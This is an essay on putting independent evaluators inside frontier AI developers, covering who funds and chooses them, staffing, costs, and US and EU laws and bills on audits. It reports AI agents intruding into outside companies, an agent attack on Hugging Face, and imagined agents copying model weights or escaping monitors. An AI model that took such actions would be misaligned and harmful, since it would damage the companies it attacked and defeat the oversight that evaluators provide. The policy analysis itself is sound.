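Bank examiners have much more authority than METR. They work for the state under powers that a bank cannot cancel. A bank can complain about its examiners, and Beim's interviews suggest that complaints sometimes worked, but it cannot choose a friendlier team. Anthropic chose METR, negotiated what the team could see, and made the commitment voluntarily.

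A company that chooses its examiner can influence the result even when the examiner is honest, by picking one whose interests or methods suit it. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them. The nuclear industry shows that companies can pay for oversight without controlling it. In 2004, the companies that the NRC regulates paid fees that covered about $546 million of its $626 million budget, according to GAO, but no plant owner could hire or dismiss its inspectors.

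Bank examiners also have agreed standards. Regulators publish rules on capital and lending, so an examiner who finds a breach can name the rule. NPR reports that AI evaluators have no uniform rules and face a lopsided balance of power with the companies they assess. If METR thinks Anthropic reads too few of its agents' transcripts, it can argue for more, but it has no accepted minimum to cite. It can hold Anthropic to the company's own safety policy, but Anthropic can change that policy.

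Large banks also have more examiners. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs doubted that six people could keep up with Anthropic's paperwork. He told Global Security Mag that the bank analogy works against the company, since large banks get "teams of resident examiners, rotating staff, and decades of examined process." JPMorgan's 65 examiners are an example of that larger staffing, though they also missed a $6 billion loss. Anthropic is much smaller than JPMorgan, so six capable people may cover a larger share of it than a comparison of headcounts suggests.

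The most important difference is still that METR has no legal power. If METR told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to keep using internally and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish its view, subject to redaction, or withdraw, but it could not order Anthropic to stop. A bank examiner in a similar dispute could ask their agency to issue an order, although Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank show that officials may use such powers too late.

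## Independence, staffing and cost

An evaluator can know a developer very well and still have reasons to judge it leniently. How strong those reasons are depends on who selects the evaluator, who pays, what other business the two organisations do together, whether the evaluator's staff own shares in the developer, and whether the developer can end the evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it works there because Anthropic chose it.

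Owning shares in the developer can give evaluators a financial interest in their findings even when the work is unpaid. Suppose an evaluator used to work for the developer and still holds $2 million of its stock. A report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost that person $100,000.

A developer rarely needs to expel an auditor to put pressure on it. Apollo Research's engagement at OpenAI lasts four months, so OpenAI could punish an unwelcome report by not offering another engagement. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Nonprofits have a similar worry. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports.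 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate their terms.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether any of this changes what auditors report comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to commission regular pollution audits from private firms that they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different system. The experiment randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in and around two cities to new rules for two years. At these plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample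 of the plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so finding more honest auditors would not have solved the whole problem.

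The lesson for AI is useful but limited. The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the effect of each change is unknown. The market they were reforming was also largely corrupt, whereas AI evaluators are mostly funded by donations and care about their scientific reputations, so similar reforms might improve their reports much less.

Random assignment would be the hardest part of Gujarat's pollution audit scheme to copy. It works when many auditors can do the same job, such as measuring emissions from a chimney. Among AI evaluators, Apollo specialises in deception and SecureBio in biology, so a lottery could easily assign the wrong one. Developers would also have to accept the evaluator they were assigned, as the plants in Gujarat did because a regulator backed the scheme. Any AI equivalent would probably need a government to license the evaluators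 or at least run the lottery.

Repeating measurements would be easier. A second evaluator could recalculate a tenth of the first one's figures from the original logs, under the same confidentiality rules. This would work well for counts and test scores, but less well for a judgement such as whether the risk of sabotage is low, because the right answer can't be measured and two honest teams may disagree.

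### Who pays for evaluators now

Donors pay for most of METR's work. They include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations that frontier developers' employees make or direct. It does accept large amounts of free model usage, which it needs for its tests and which a company could withdraw.

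Tom's Guide reports that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Working unpaid therefore did not give METR full control over what it published, but it made refusing an edit easier because METR had no fee to lose.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, also refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, and took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

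Accenture is in a very different position because Anthropic is paying directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic justified this by the importance and urgency of the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic also said funding should eventually come "from pooled or government sources". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but accounts differ on whether this money is for embedded evaluation or for AI safety more broadly.

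Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has a business relationship with Anthropic that may be a larger conflict of interest than the fee. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, which planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture now makes money by helping other companies adopt the models that Faculty is supposed to criticise. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe in some common business use, Accenture would have to explain the finding to its clients.

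Accenture would have the same problem if it evaluated OpenAI instead. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having both partners might make Accenture less dependent on either, but it gives Accenture a general interest in businesses trusting AI.

Goodfire, the interpretability company among OpenAI's four assessors, depends on investors, so it has to find customers, and a large AI developer would be a good one. Goodfire's announcement of its April 2025 funding round named Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, among the investors. A small stake probably has little influence on Goodfire's researchers, but OpenAI has reason to worry about what they learn, and readers might wonder whether the stake influenced a harsh report. The conflict matters less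 if Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's staff find faults than if it certifies OpenAI's safety to the public.

These ties are hard to trace across the industry. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Developers did 68% of these evaluations themselves. A few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers they were helping to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided most of the funding. The mapping includes only disclosed ties, so there are probably more.

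Donations avoid the most direct conflict of interest but can create others. A donor may own shares in an AI company, or may care strongly about one kind of risk and fund only the evaluators who study it. Donations can also stop, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that frontier developers pay into a common assessment fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first contributors together.

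A common fund would resemble the central pool in Gujarat, as long as the contributors did not decide who received the money. If they did, an evaluator who upset one of them might lose work at all of them, which would be worse than depending on a single client. An independent board should therefore choose the evaluators and set their fees, and each developer should commit to contributing for several years so that it cannot stop paying after a bad report.

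### The open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. The forum's twelve members describe themselves as leading research organisations. More than 100 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research. The signatories welcomed the companies' interest in embedding evaluators and asked every frontier developer to embed them.

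The signatories set minimum conditions for independence. Frontier developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, and the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them". It should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings, and should keep full editorial control. The signatories also want each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access.

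Accenture clearly fails the test on other business. It may pass the test on payment, because a fixed fee does not depend on what Faculty finds. But an evaluator hoping for renewal has much the same incentive as one promised a bonus for good news, and the signatories' wording does not clearly cover hopes of renewal. METR formally passes both tests, and its main weakness is that it needs future access.

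AI companies have accepted some measures to protect evaluators' independence. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once and that its agreement with Accenture is not exclusive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI said in September that assessors should have "editorial independence" and that both sides should disclose conflicts of interest. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

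None of these statements covers Accenture's commercial partnership, and when NPR asked about it, Accenture pointed to the press releases. A useful answer would have explained whether Faculty's evaluators can earn bonuses from Accenture's sales of Claude services, and who at Accenture can see their drafts.

The letter's organisers have interests of their own. Many of the Forum's members evaluate AI systems, so a rule that excludes a giant consulting firm also removes a competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the members are closely tied to the industry they want to check. He traces much of their funding to charities connected with effective altruism, a movement long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and lists people who have moved between the organisations. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, once advised OpenAI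 on policy and ethics. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has separately questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, which several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. He argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that it is lenient about family and friends, and that it lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He illustrates this with an invented evaluator who used to own part of the company he is assessing, and whose sister still works there and offers him a lucrative job during the assessment.

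Most of these gaps are easy to close. The Forum could require evaluators to declare any job offer at once and to leave the assessment if they consider accepting it. It could also make large donors disclose their holdings, and could bar people from assessing an employer they left less than two years ago. This last rule would shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators, because the people who understand how a developer trains its models have often worked for one. An exception might make sense for someone with rare knowledge, if the report discloses the connection and a colleague with no such connection checks the work.

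Disclosure will not fix evaluators' dependence on developers for future access, a problem that Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address. An evaluator that declares it hopes to return next year still needs the developer's permission. To fix this, the developer would have to give up some control, for example by signing a three-year agreement and letting an outside panel decide whether the developer has good cause to end it.

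Personal ties between evaluators and developers are a weaker reason to doubt the evaluators' independence. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, and Apollo's head of research complained about OpenAI's conduct while the work was still under way, which captured organisations would be unlikely to do. However, outsiders cannot know how many criticisms evaluators softened or dropped, and METR has admitted leaving some unflattering claims out of its four-company report.

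### Six people at a frontier developer

The field is tiny compared with the companies it assesses. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, excluding its leadership, while the leading developers employ thousands. Six embedded evaluators equal about a quarter of that technical staff. Kevin Werbach, who directs a laboratory on accountable AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the system of evaluators is "not robust enough right now".

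Funding for independent evaluators is growing quickly. METR raised roughly $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR in October 2024, which is more than all the contributions it reported for that year. For-profit evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which tests how models perform on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

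Trained people will probably remain harder to find than funding. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, placing six-person teams at five developers would require 30 different people, more than METR's entire listed technical staff.

Critics of Anthropic's arrangement doubt that six people can keep up with a frontier developer. At a developer with 3,000 employees, a team of six would have one evaluator for every 500 employees. That is proportionally more evaluators than JPMorgan had examiners in 2012, when it had 65 for about 260,000 employees, or one for every 4,000. But headcount understates the work at an AI company, where agents now make an enormous number of decisions that someone might want to check.

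A small team can still learn a lot from samples. Suppose each of the six works 1,800 hours a year and spends a third of that time reading transcripts of agents' work, at ten minutes each. Together they would read 21,600 transcripts a year. If these were a random sample and none showed misbehaviour, the team could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 7,200, whether the company had a million sessions or a billion. The team could rule out common misbehaviour of the kinds a reader can recognise.

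Rare misbehaviour is much harder to detect. At a company with a million agent sessions a month, a rate of 1 in 7,200 could mean about 140 bad sessions a month. A team of thirty reading at the same pace could bring that figure down to about 28. If one of those 28 involved an agent copying a model's weights to an outside server, the larger sample would offer little reassurance. To find such cases, evaluators need good automated monitors and someone who knows where to look. Adding more readers is an inefficient substitute.

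A better argument for a bigger team is that it could cover more subjects. A team of six might include two specialists in monitoring and one each in training, security, incidents and company policy. It would have nobody to cover biology, or to cover security when its only security specialist was on leave. The letter's signatories want several small teams from different organisations, which could fill these gaps, though each team would need its own agreement and protections for secrets.

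A team of six can investigate a few important questions well, but it can't vouch for a whole company. Its reports should name the areas that nobody examined, so that readers do not mistake a good result on monitoring for a good result on everything.

### What a team would cost

This example uses assumed figures chosen for easy arithmetic, and no evaluator has published a comparable budget. If an embedded evaluator costs $500,000 a year in pay and benefits, a team of six costs $3 million. Doubling this to cover computing, security, management and legal advice gives $6 million a year, or $30 million for teams at five developers.

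The developer also has to pay for its own staff's time. Each evaluator might take up half of a full-time employee's time with answering questions, finding records and checking drafts for secrets. If a full-time employee costs the company $1 million a year, that comes to $500,000 a year per evaluator.

| Assumed annual cost | Six evaluators | Thirty evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' pay and benefits | $3 million | $15 million |
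| With computing and support | $6 million | $30 million |
| Developer's staff time | $3 million | $15 million |
| Total at one developer | $9 million | $45 million |
| Total at five developers | $45 million | $225 million |

The $6 million budget for a small team is realistic in scale. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) said that METR could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work. Computing is the least certain expense. The attacker who stole METR's key in March used model time at a rate of more than $10 million a year. An embedded team that ran agents as heavily would quickly exceed its budget unless the developer supplied the computing for free, which would give the developer one more thing it could take away from the team.

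METR's $71 million, if spent on nothing else, would pay for six-person teams at all five developers for a little over two years, or thirty-person teams for less than six months. Donors could thus support a small version of embedding but probably not a large one. The developers could easily afford either. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, which would cover the $150 million annual cost of thirty-person teams at all five developers, excluding the developers' own staff time.

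A remote audit is much cheaper. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their lowest assurance level, which covers one system, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Two of these a year at each of five developers would cost $3 million to $6 million, a tenth to a fifth of the $30 million for the small embedded teams. But most of the extra money in an embedded programme pays for time and depth, because the teams work continuously for a year while an audit is a brief review. If the same six people had the same access from home, they would need the same salaries and nearly as much computing, so the developer would save little more than office space.

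Delay could cost a developer more than any of this. If a new model would add $1 billion a year to a developer's revenue, each week of delay would cost about $19 million, roughly three times the annual budget of a six-person team, although some customers would buy later. According to NPR, AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, while SecureBio had four to test Astra. In this example, delaying a release by the other 16 business days would cost the developer about $60 million.

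Evaluators can avoid much of that delay by starting earlier. A team with continuous access can test checkpoints during training, write most of its report before the final model exists, and spend the last few days repeating the most important tests. Remote evaluators could do the same if the developer sent them early checkpoints. However, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

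## Voluntary pledges and laws

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. The frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York would not have given METR the right to do so, and neither would the European Union's AI Act. Some of these laws provide for other outside checks, and two US federal proposals would go further. Several of the laws and proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to check AI developers. The table compares the main instruments as of December 2026.

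| Instrument | Does it require an outside audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Is there a right to be onsite? | What follows from a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** (voluntary, September 2026) | Companies promise one, with no legal duty | The company | No | A committee of the company's board should ensure that it fixes the problem |
| **Illinois SB 315** (audits from 2028) | Yes, every year | The developer | No, but the developer can insist that the auditor work there | Publication with redactions; a fine if the developer broke the law or its own framework |
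| **California SB 813** (effective January 2027) | No | The state recognises IVOs, and taking part is voluntary | No | No penalty in the legislature's digest |
| **California AB 1405** (early draft) | No; it covers audits that other state laws require | Depends on the other law | Depends on the other law | Depends on the other law |
| **New York RAISE Act** | No | Nobody | No | There is no audit to produce one |
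| **EU AI Act** (Commission enforcement since August 2026) | Not in the Act; signatories of the Code of Practice accept outside evaluation, with exceptions | The developer under the Code; the Commission for its own evaluations | No, but the Commission can request access to the model and source code | The Commission can seek fixes or withdrawal of the model, backed by fines |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill) | Yes: yearly audits for large developers, continuing assessment for the largest | The developer, though the largest must pick a licensed IVO | No explicit right, but access to staff and systems | Reports to the government; in an emergency, an order to stop using the model |
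| **Great American AI Act** (draft) | Yes, continuing oversight by licensed IVOs | Probably the developer | None in published summaries | Attorneys general can go to court |

### The Accord and the state laws

The Accord leaves the company in control at almost every step. One signatory could give METR full access for a year, another could pay a consultancy to read documents for two weeks, and both could say they had kept their word. The Accord's main safeguard is that the board committee must be independent, and directors may find it hard to ignore a bad report they have received in writing.

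Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, Senate text) covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a written plan, called a framework, for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must hire an auditor every year to check that it complies. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

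The auditor mostly checks the developer against its own promises. Suppose one developer promises to review every serious alert about its agents within a day and often takes two, while another promises only to review alerts "as appropriate". The first could get the worse report even if it is much safer. The law lists subjects that every framework must address, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight, but it lets the developer set most of the thresholds.

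SB 315 mentions work on the developer's premises only as a restriction on the auditor. To protect secrets, the developer may ban the auditor from copying or removing documents and may require "on-premise review". The auditor has no right to insist on working onsite. The text entitles the auditor to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the job but does not mention staff or computer systems, so an auditor could review documents onsite without getting to question any engineers.

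Its protection for employees also does not cover reports to auditors. It covers safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state and federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with power to investigate. The state's general whistleblower law might still help an engineer who told the auditor instead.

After a bad audit, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. It can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, such as breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue, so publicity may be the greater deterrent. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the law's text entitles that official to see only the version of the report that the developer has redacted.

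California's approach is looser. SB 53, its earlier frontier AI law, requires no outside audit, and neither does SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state has until January 2028 to begin selecting and regulating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which will report to it every year.

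An earlier version of SB 813 offered developers a reward for taking part. If someone sued over harm from a certified AI system, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise, according to the legislature's digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers dropped that presumption, probably wisely, since nobody yet knows how much a certificate is worth. But without it, developers have little reason other than their reputation to seek certification.

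An early draft of AB 1405 on LegiPlex would have had the state run an enrolment scheme for AI auditors. The draft defined a covered audit as one that another state law already requires, so the bill itself would not have required any developer to hire an auditor.

New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, has no equivalent of the Illinois audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It relies on developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as the common pattern in recent AI rules.

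### The European Commission's powers

The EU gives a public body more power than any of the state laws do. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's documents leave doubt about whether it complies, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts for this work, so the developer does not choose them.

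The Commission can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious problem, Article 93 lets it ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses may face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are strong, but they are essentially powers to audit remotely. Article 92 does not provide for placing a team in the developer's offices, attending meetings or searching internal messages. It would be better suited to investigating a particular model than to checking whether a company has followed its own safety policy for the past year.

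### The federal proposals

The most detailed U.S. plan is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four colleagues. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill has two levels of outside checking. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, but the auditor would also have access to staff and systems. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire an IVO licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, including those for models it uses only internally. A company with a weak framework could therefore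 pass its yearly audit but fail the IVO's assessment.

"Adequate" has an unusual meaning here, because an IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. METR and Apollo Research know how to test whether a model can escape its monitors, but few evaluators have special skill in estimating the value of benefits such as faster drug research and weighing it against a small chance of mass death. The under secretary's regulations would need to explain how to do this, or two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

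At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not get it softened before the government saw it. Suppose the IVO reported that OpenAI's monitors missed a common kind of sabotage. OpenAI would have 14 days to say what it planned to do about this. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was good enough. By the thirtieth day, OpenAI would have to send the government a response that included the IVO's opinion and publish the report, explaining any redactions.

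If OpenAI missed these deadlines or denied the IVO access, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill does not set a penalty for a poor plan. It leaves the under secretary to specify when corrective action becomes mandatory, so the bill's effect would depend largely on regulations that nobody has written.

The process would be faster for an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO would have 72 hours to refer the risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could order the company to suspend training, release or internal use of the model. METR has no such referral process at Anthropic.

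The bill would also have allowed the government to review redactions like those in METR's November report on Anthropic. Officials could have read the full version of an IVO's report, and the under secretary could have ruled on whether the redactions were too broad. The public would still not have seen the redacted evidence.

An IVO could request unredacted records and meetings with staff, and it would have to report any serious limits the company imposed on its access. This is close to the access METR has at Anthropic, except that the IVO would have to request what it wanted to see. To browse internal messages for things it did not know to ask about, it would have to argue that this was "reasonably necessary" for its assessment.

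The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under the draft, CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, would license the IVOs. The IVOs would report violations to federal and state attorneys general, who could then ask a court for an order or penalties. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* praised this as accountability without "a unilateral veto" for the government. The emergency power that the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Secretary is much closer to a veto.

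Passing the FRONTIER Act could also undo some of what Illinois has done. According to a BillTrack50 summary, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. That would be a good trade for supporters of outside checks if the federal system worked, but a bad one if the under secretary took years to license an IVO.

### Licensed private verifiers

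Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea behind IVOs under the name "regulatory markets". The government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private organisations to check for it. These organisations compete for developers' business. Dean Ball has defended a version that he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned the idea into model legislation. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs, and Virginia is studying the model.

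Supporters argue that agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and that rules written in advance soon go out of date. They say competing specialists could improve their tests without waiting for a new statute. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) adds that organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio already have the expertise, but that there is no system that requires independent evaluation and rewards people for doing it. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, so he has a stake in the approach's success.

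Their best evidence is that Anthropic's models intruded into three outside companies. Anthropic noticed the intrusions only months later, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records, and no outside institution would have made it tell anyone. They overstate their case when they say that the public knows about the Hugging Face attack only because the companies chose to disclose it, since they also report that Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity.

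The main criticism is that the developer usually picks and pays the organisation that will judge it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, argues that this gives IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. Its alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that went easy on a reckless developer would lose its own money when something went wrong, so it would have a reason to investigate properly. (The essay also describes SB 813 as having failed, but Newsom signed it.)

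The FRONTIER Act tries to discourage leniency by putting an IVO's licence at risk if a model it verified proves inadequately safe, unless the IVO had already warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The under secretary could also order another assessment to check an IVO's findings. Reassessment is the more useful measure because disasters are too rare for lenient IVOs to be punished quickly. If a lenient IVO's client had a 2% chance each year of a disaster that exposed the bad work, the IVO would have a 90% chance of going undiscovered for five years, while a strict IVO might lose the client after its first report.

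The bill also shields IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct, which is the opposite of the insurance proposal's approach. Without the shield, a nonprofit with a few dozen staff might refuse the work because it could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But the shield removes one of the few penalties for careless approval.

Insurers have little financial reason to distinguish between disasters that would both exceed their capital. An insurer with $5 billion in capital can lose no more than that, whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $100 billion. Insurers also need information before they can set a price. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and that independent verification would provide one. If they are right, insurance depends on a verifier first getting access to the developer,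 and someone still has to decide who appoints that verifier.

Defenders of private verifiers usually reply to critics that agencies lack the expertise to do better. That justifies using private specialists, but it is a poor reason to let the developer choose among them. An official needs little technical knowledge to assign a company one of five licensed IVOs and pay the IVO from a common fund, much as Gujarat's regulator did with its pollution auditors. If the official assigned an IVO with the wrong speciality, the IVO could subcontract parts of the assessment under the FRONTIER Act. One that knew little biology, for example, could bring in SecureBio.

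Fathom accepts part of the criticism. It considers catastrophic risks too serious for voluntary participation, and concedes that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary checks "more naturally" than mandatory ones. It objects to OpenAI's preferred policy, under which developers would hire their own auditors and the auditors would not need a government licence. Fathom prefers Anthropic's proposals, which include licensing and pooled funding.

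### An outside team with government backing

Leicht wants the government to give evaluators such as METR standing access to frontier developers. The evaluators would investigate incidents when officials asked, and at other times would observe how developers made safety decisions. They could not order changes themselves, but would alert an official who could if they saw something alarming.

Leicht prefers outsiders for political as well as technical reasons. Several departments want control of AI policy, and expertise built inside one of them could be wasted if another wins. An outside organisation could serve whichever wins. He also calls his preference a "libertarian impulse", because he does not want political officials inside private companies and thinks an outside team puts some distance between the two.

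In this design, the government would require access, so evaluators would no longer need the developer's permission to return. Leicht argues that this would make them less vulnerable to capture, since they could annoy the developer without losing access. He admits that friendly relationships would still give them blind spots, and that the government would need some of its own staff to supervise them. He also worries that the field is too small. He considers METR the closest to ready and thinks Apollo Research is approaching readiness, but says the few other organisations are far from able to do the whole job.

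The weakest part of the plan is how it would start. Leicht doubts that Congress would act in time, so he suggests that the White House tell the companies what it wants, by telephone if necessary. He expects them to comply to avoid risking their stock market listings or their relations with the administration. He acknowledges that this may not be quite constitutional and that it concentrates power in an objectionable way.

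An informal arrangement would also be fragile. A president who can get evaluators into a company with a phone call can have them removed the same way, perhaps after a donation or a quarrel, and the evaluators would have no statute to cite. A company that had offended the White House would have no clear way to appeal against an investigation that it thought was a punishment. Leicht would prefer legislation and offers the informal arrangement as a stopgap, to be followed by formal agreements and eventually a law. The stopgap would be safer if the government at least put each request in writing and published it within a few months.

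### Direct government inspection

The third option is for public officials to inspect developers, as they do banks and nuclear plants. They could enter with legal authority and would not depend on the developer for future business. An agency could also compare conditions at all the companies without asking their permission.

Leicht thinks the American government lacks the people for this. He says the National Security Agency has some ability to run evaluations and CAISI has talented staff, but he thinks CAISI is too entangled in Commerce Department politics to have the administration's full trust. He also expects that a developer's safety staff would avoid talking to officials.

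There is a shortage of expertise, but it is not permanent. In 2025, CAISI found and exploited serious flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which suggests that a small government team can do demanding technical work in at least one field. An agency can also bring in outside specialists, as Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows. Hiring hundreds of inspectors who understand training runs would be much harder while the companies offer them several times the pay.

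The risk of political abuse seems the more serious objection. An inspector who can read every internal message at a company could pass commercial secrets to a favoured rival, or look for material that would embarrass the administration's critics. Bank supervision manages similar dangers with confidentiality laws and established procedures, but a new AI inspectorate would have neither at first. For the next few years, a public body that appoints and pays private evaluators would be easier to set up, and could still call on government powers when an evaluator found an emergency.

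### The case for leaving it voluntary

Voluntary agreements are much quicker than laws. Anthropic announced METR's team 33 days after Dario Amodei published his pledge. Illinois's law requires no audits until 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the governor signed it, according to Latham & Watkins. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. Their assessments might not begin until mid-2028.

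Companies can also revise an agreement when it stops making sense, while a statute may be out of date within weeks. Pritzker signed SB 315 days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Under the Senate's text, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack probably would not have qualified on that ground, though it might have qualified on another if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The FRONTIER Act, introduced two weeks after the signing, has no such injury requirement.

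A willing company may show evaluators more than any law would require. Anthropic's openness with METR is one example. A company that is legally compelled to admit an auditor may send every question to its lawyers and hand over only what the statute requires. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. Because they were free to leave the system, their approval does not show that they would accept a mandatory one.

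These are good reasons not to write today's access terms into law in detail, but they are weaker reasons to have no law, because a voluntary system works best at companies that would give evaluators little cause for concern anyway. Musk did not promise access to xAI, and nobody could force OpenAI to deliver everything Altman had promised. A developer with something serious to hide could refuse evaluators and lose little except goodwill.

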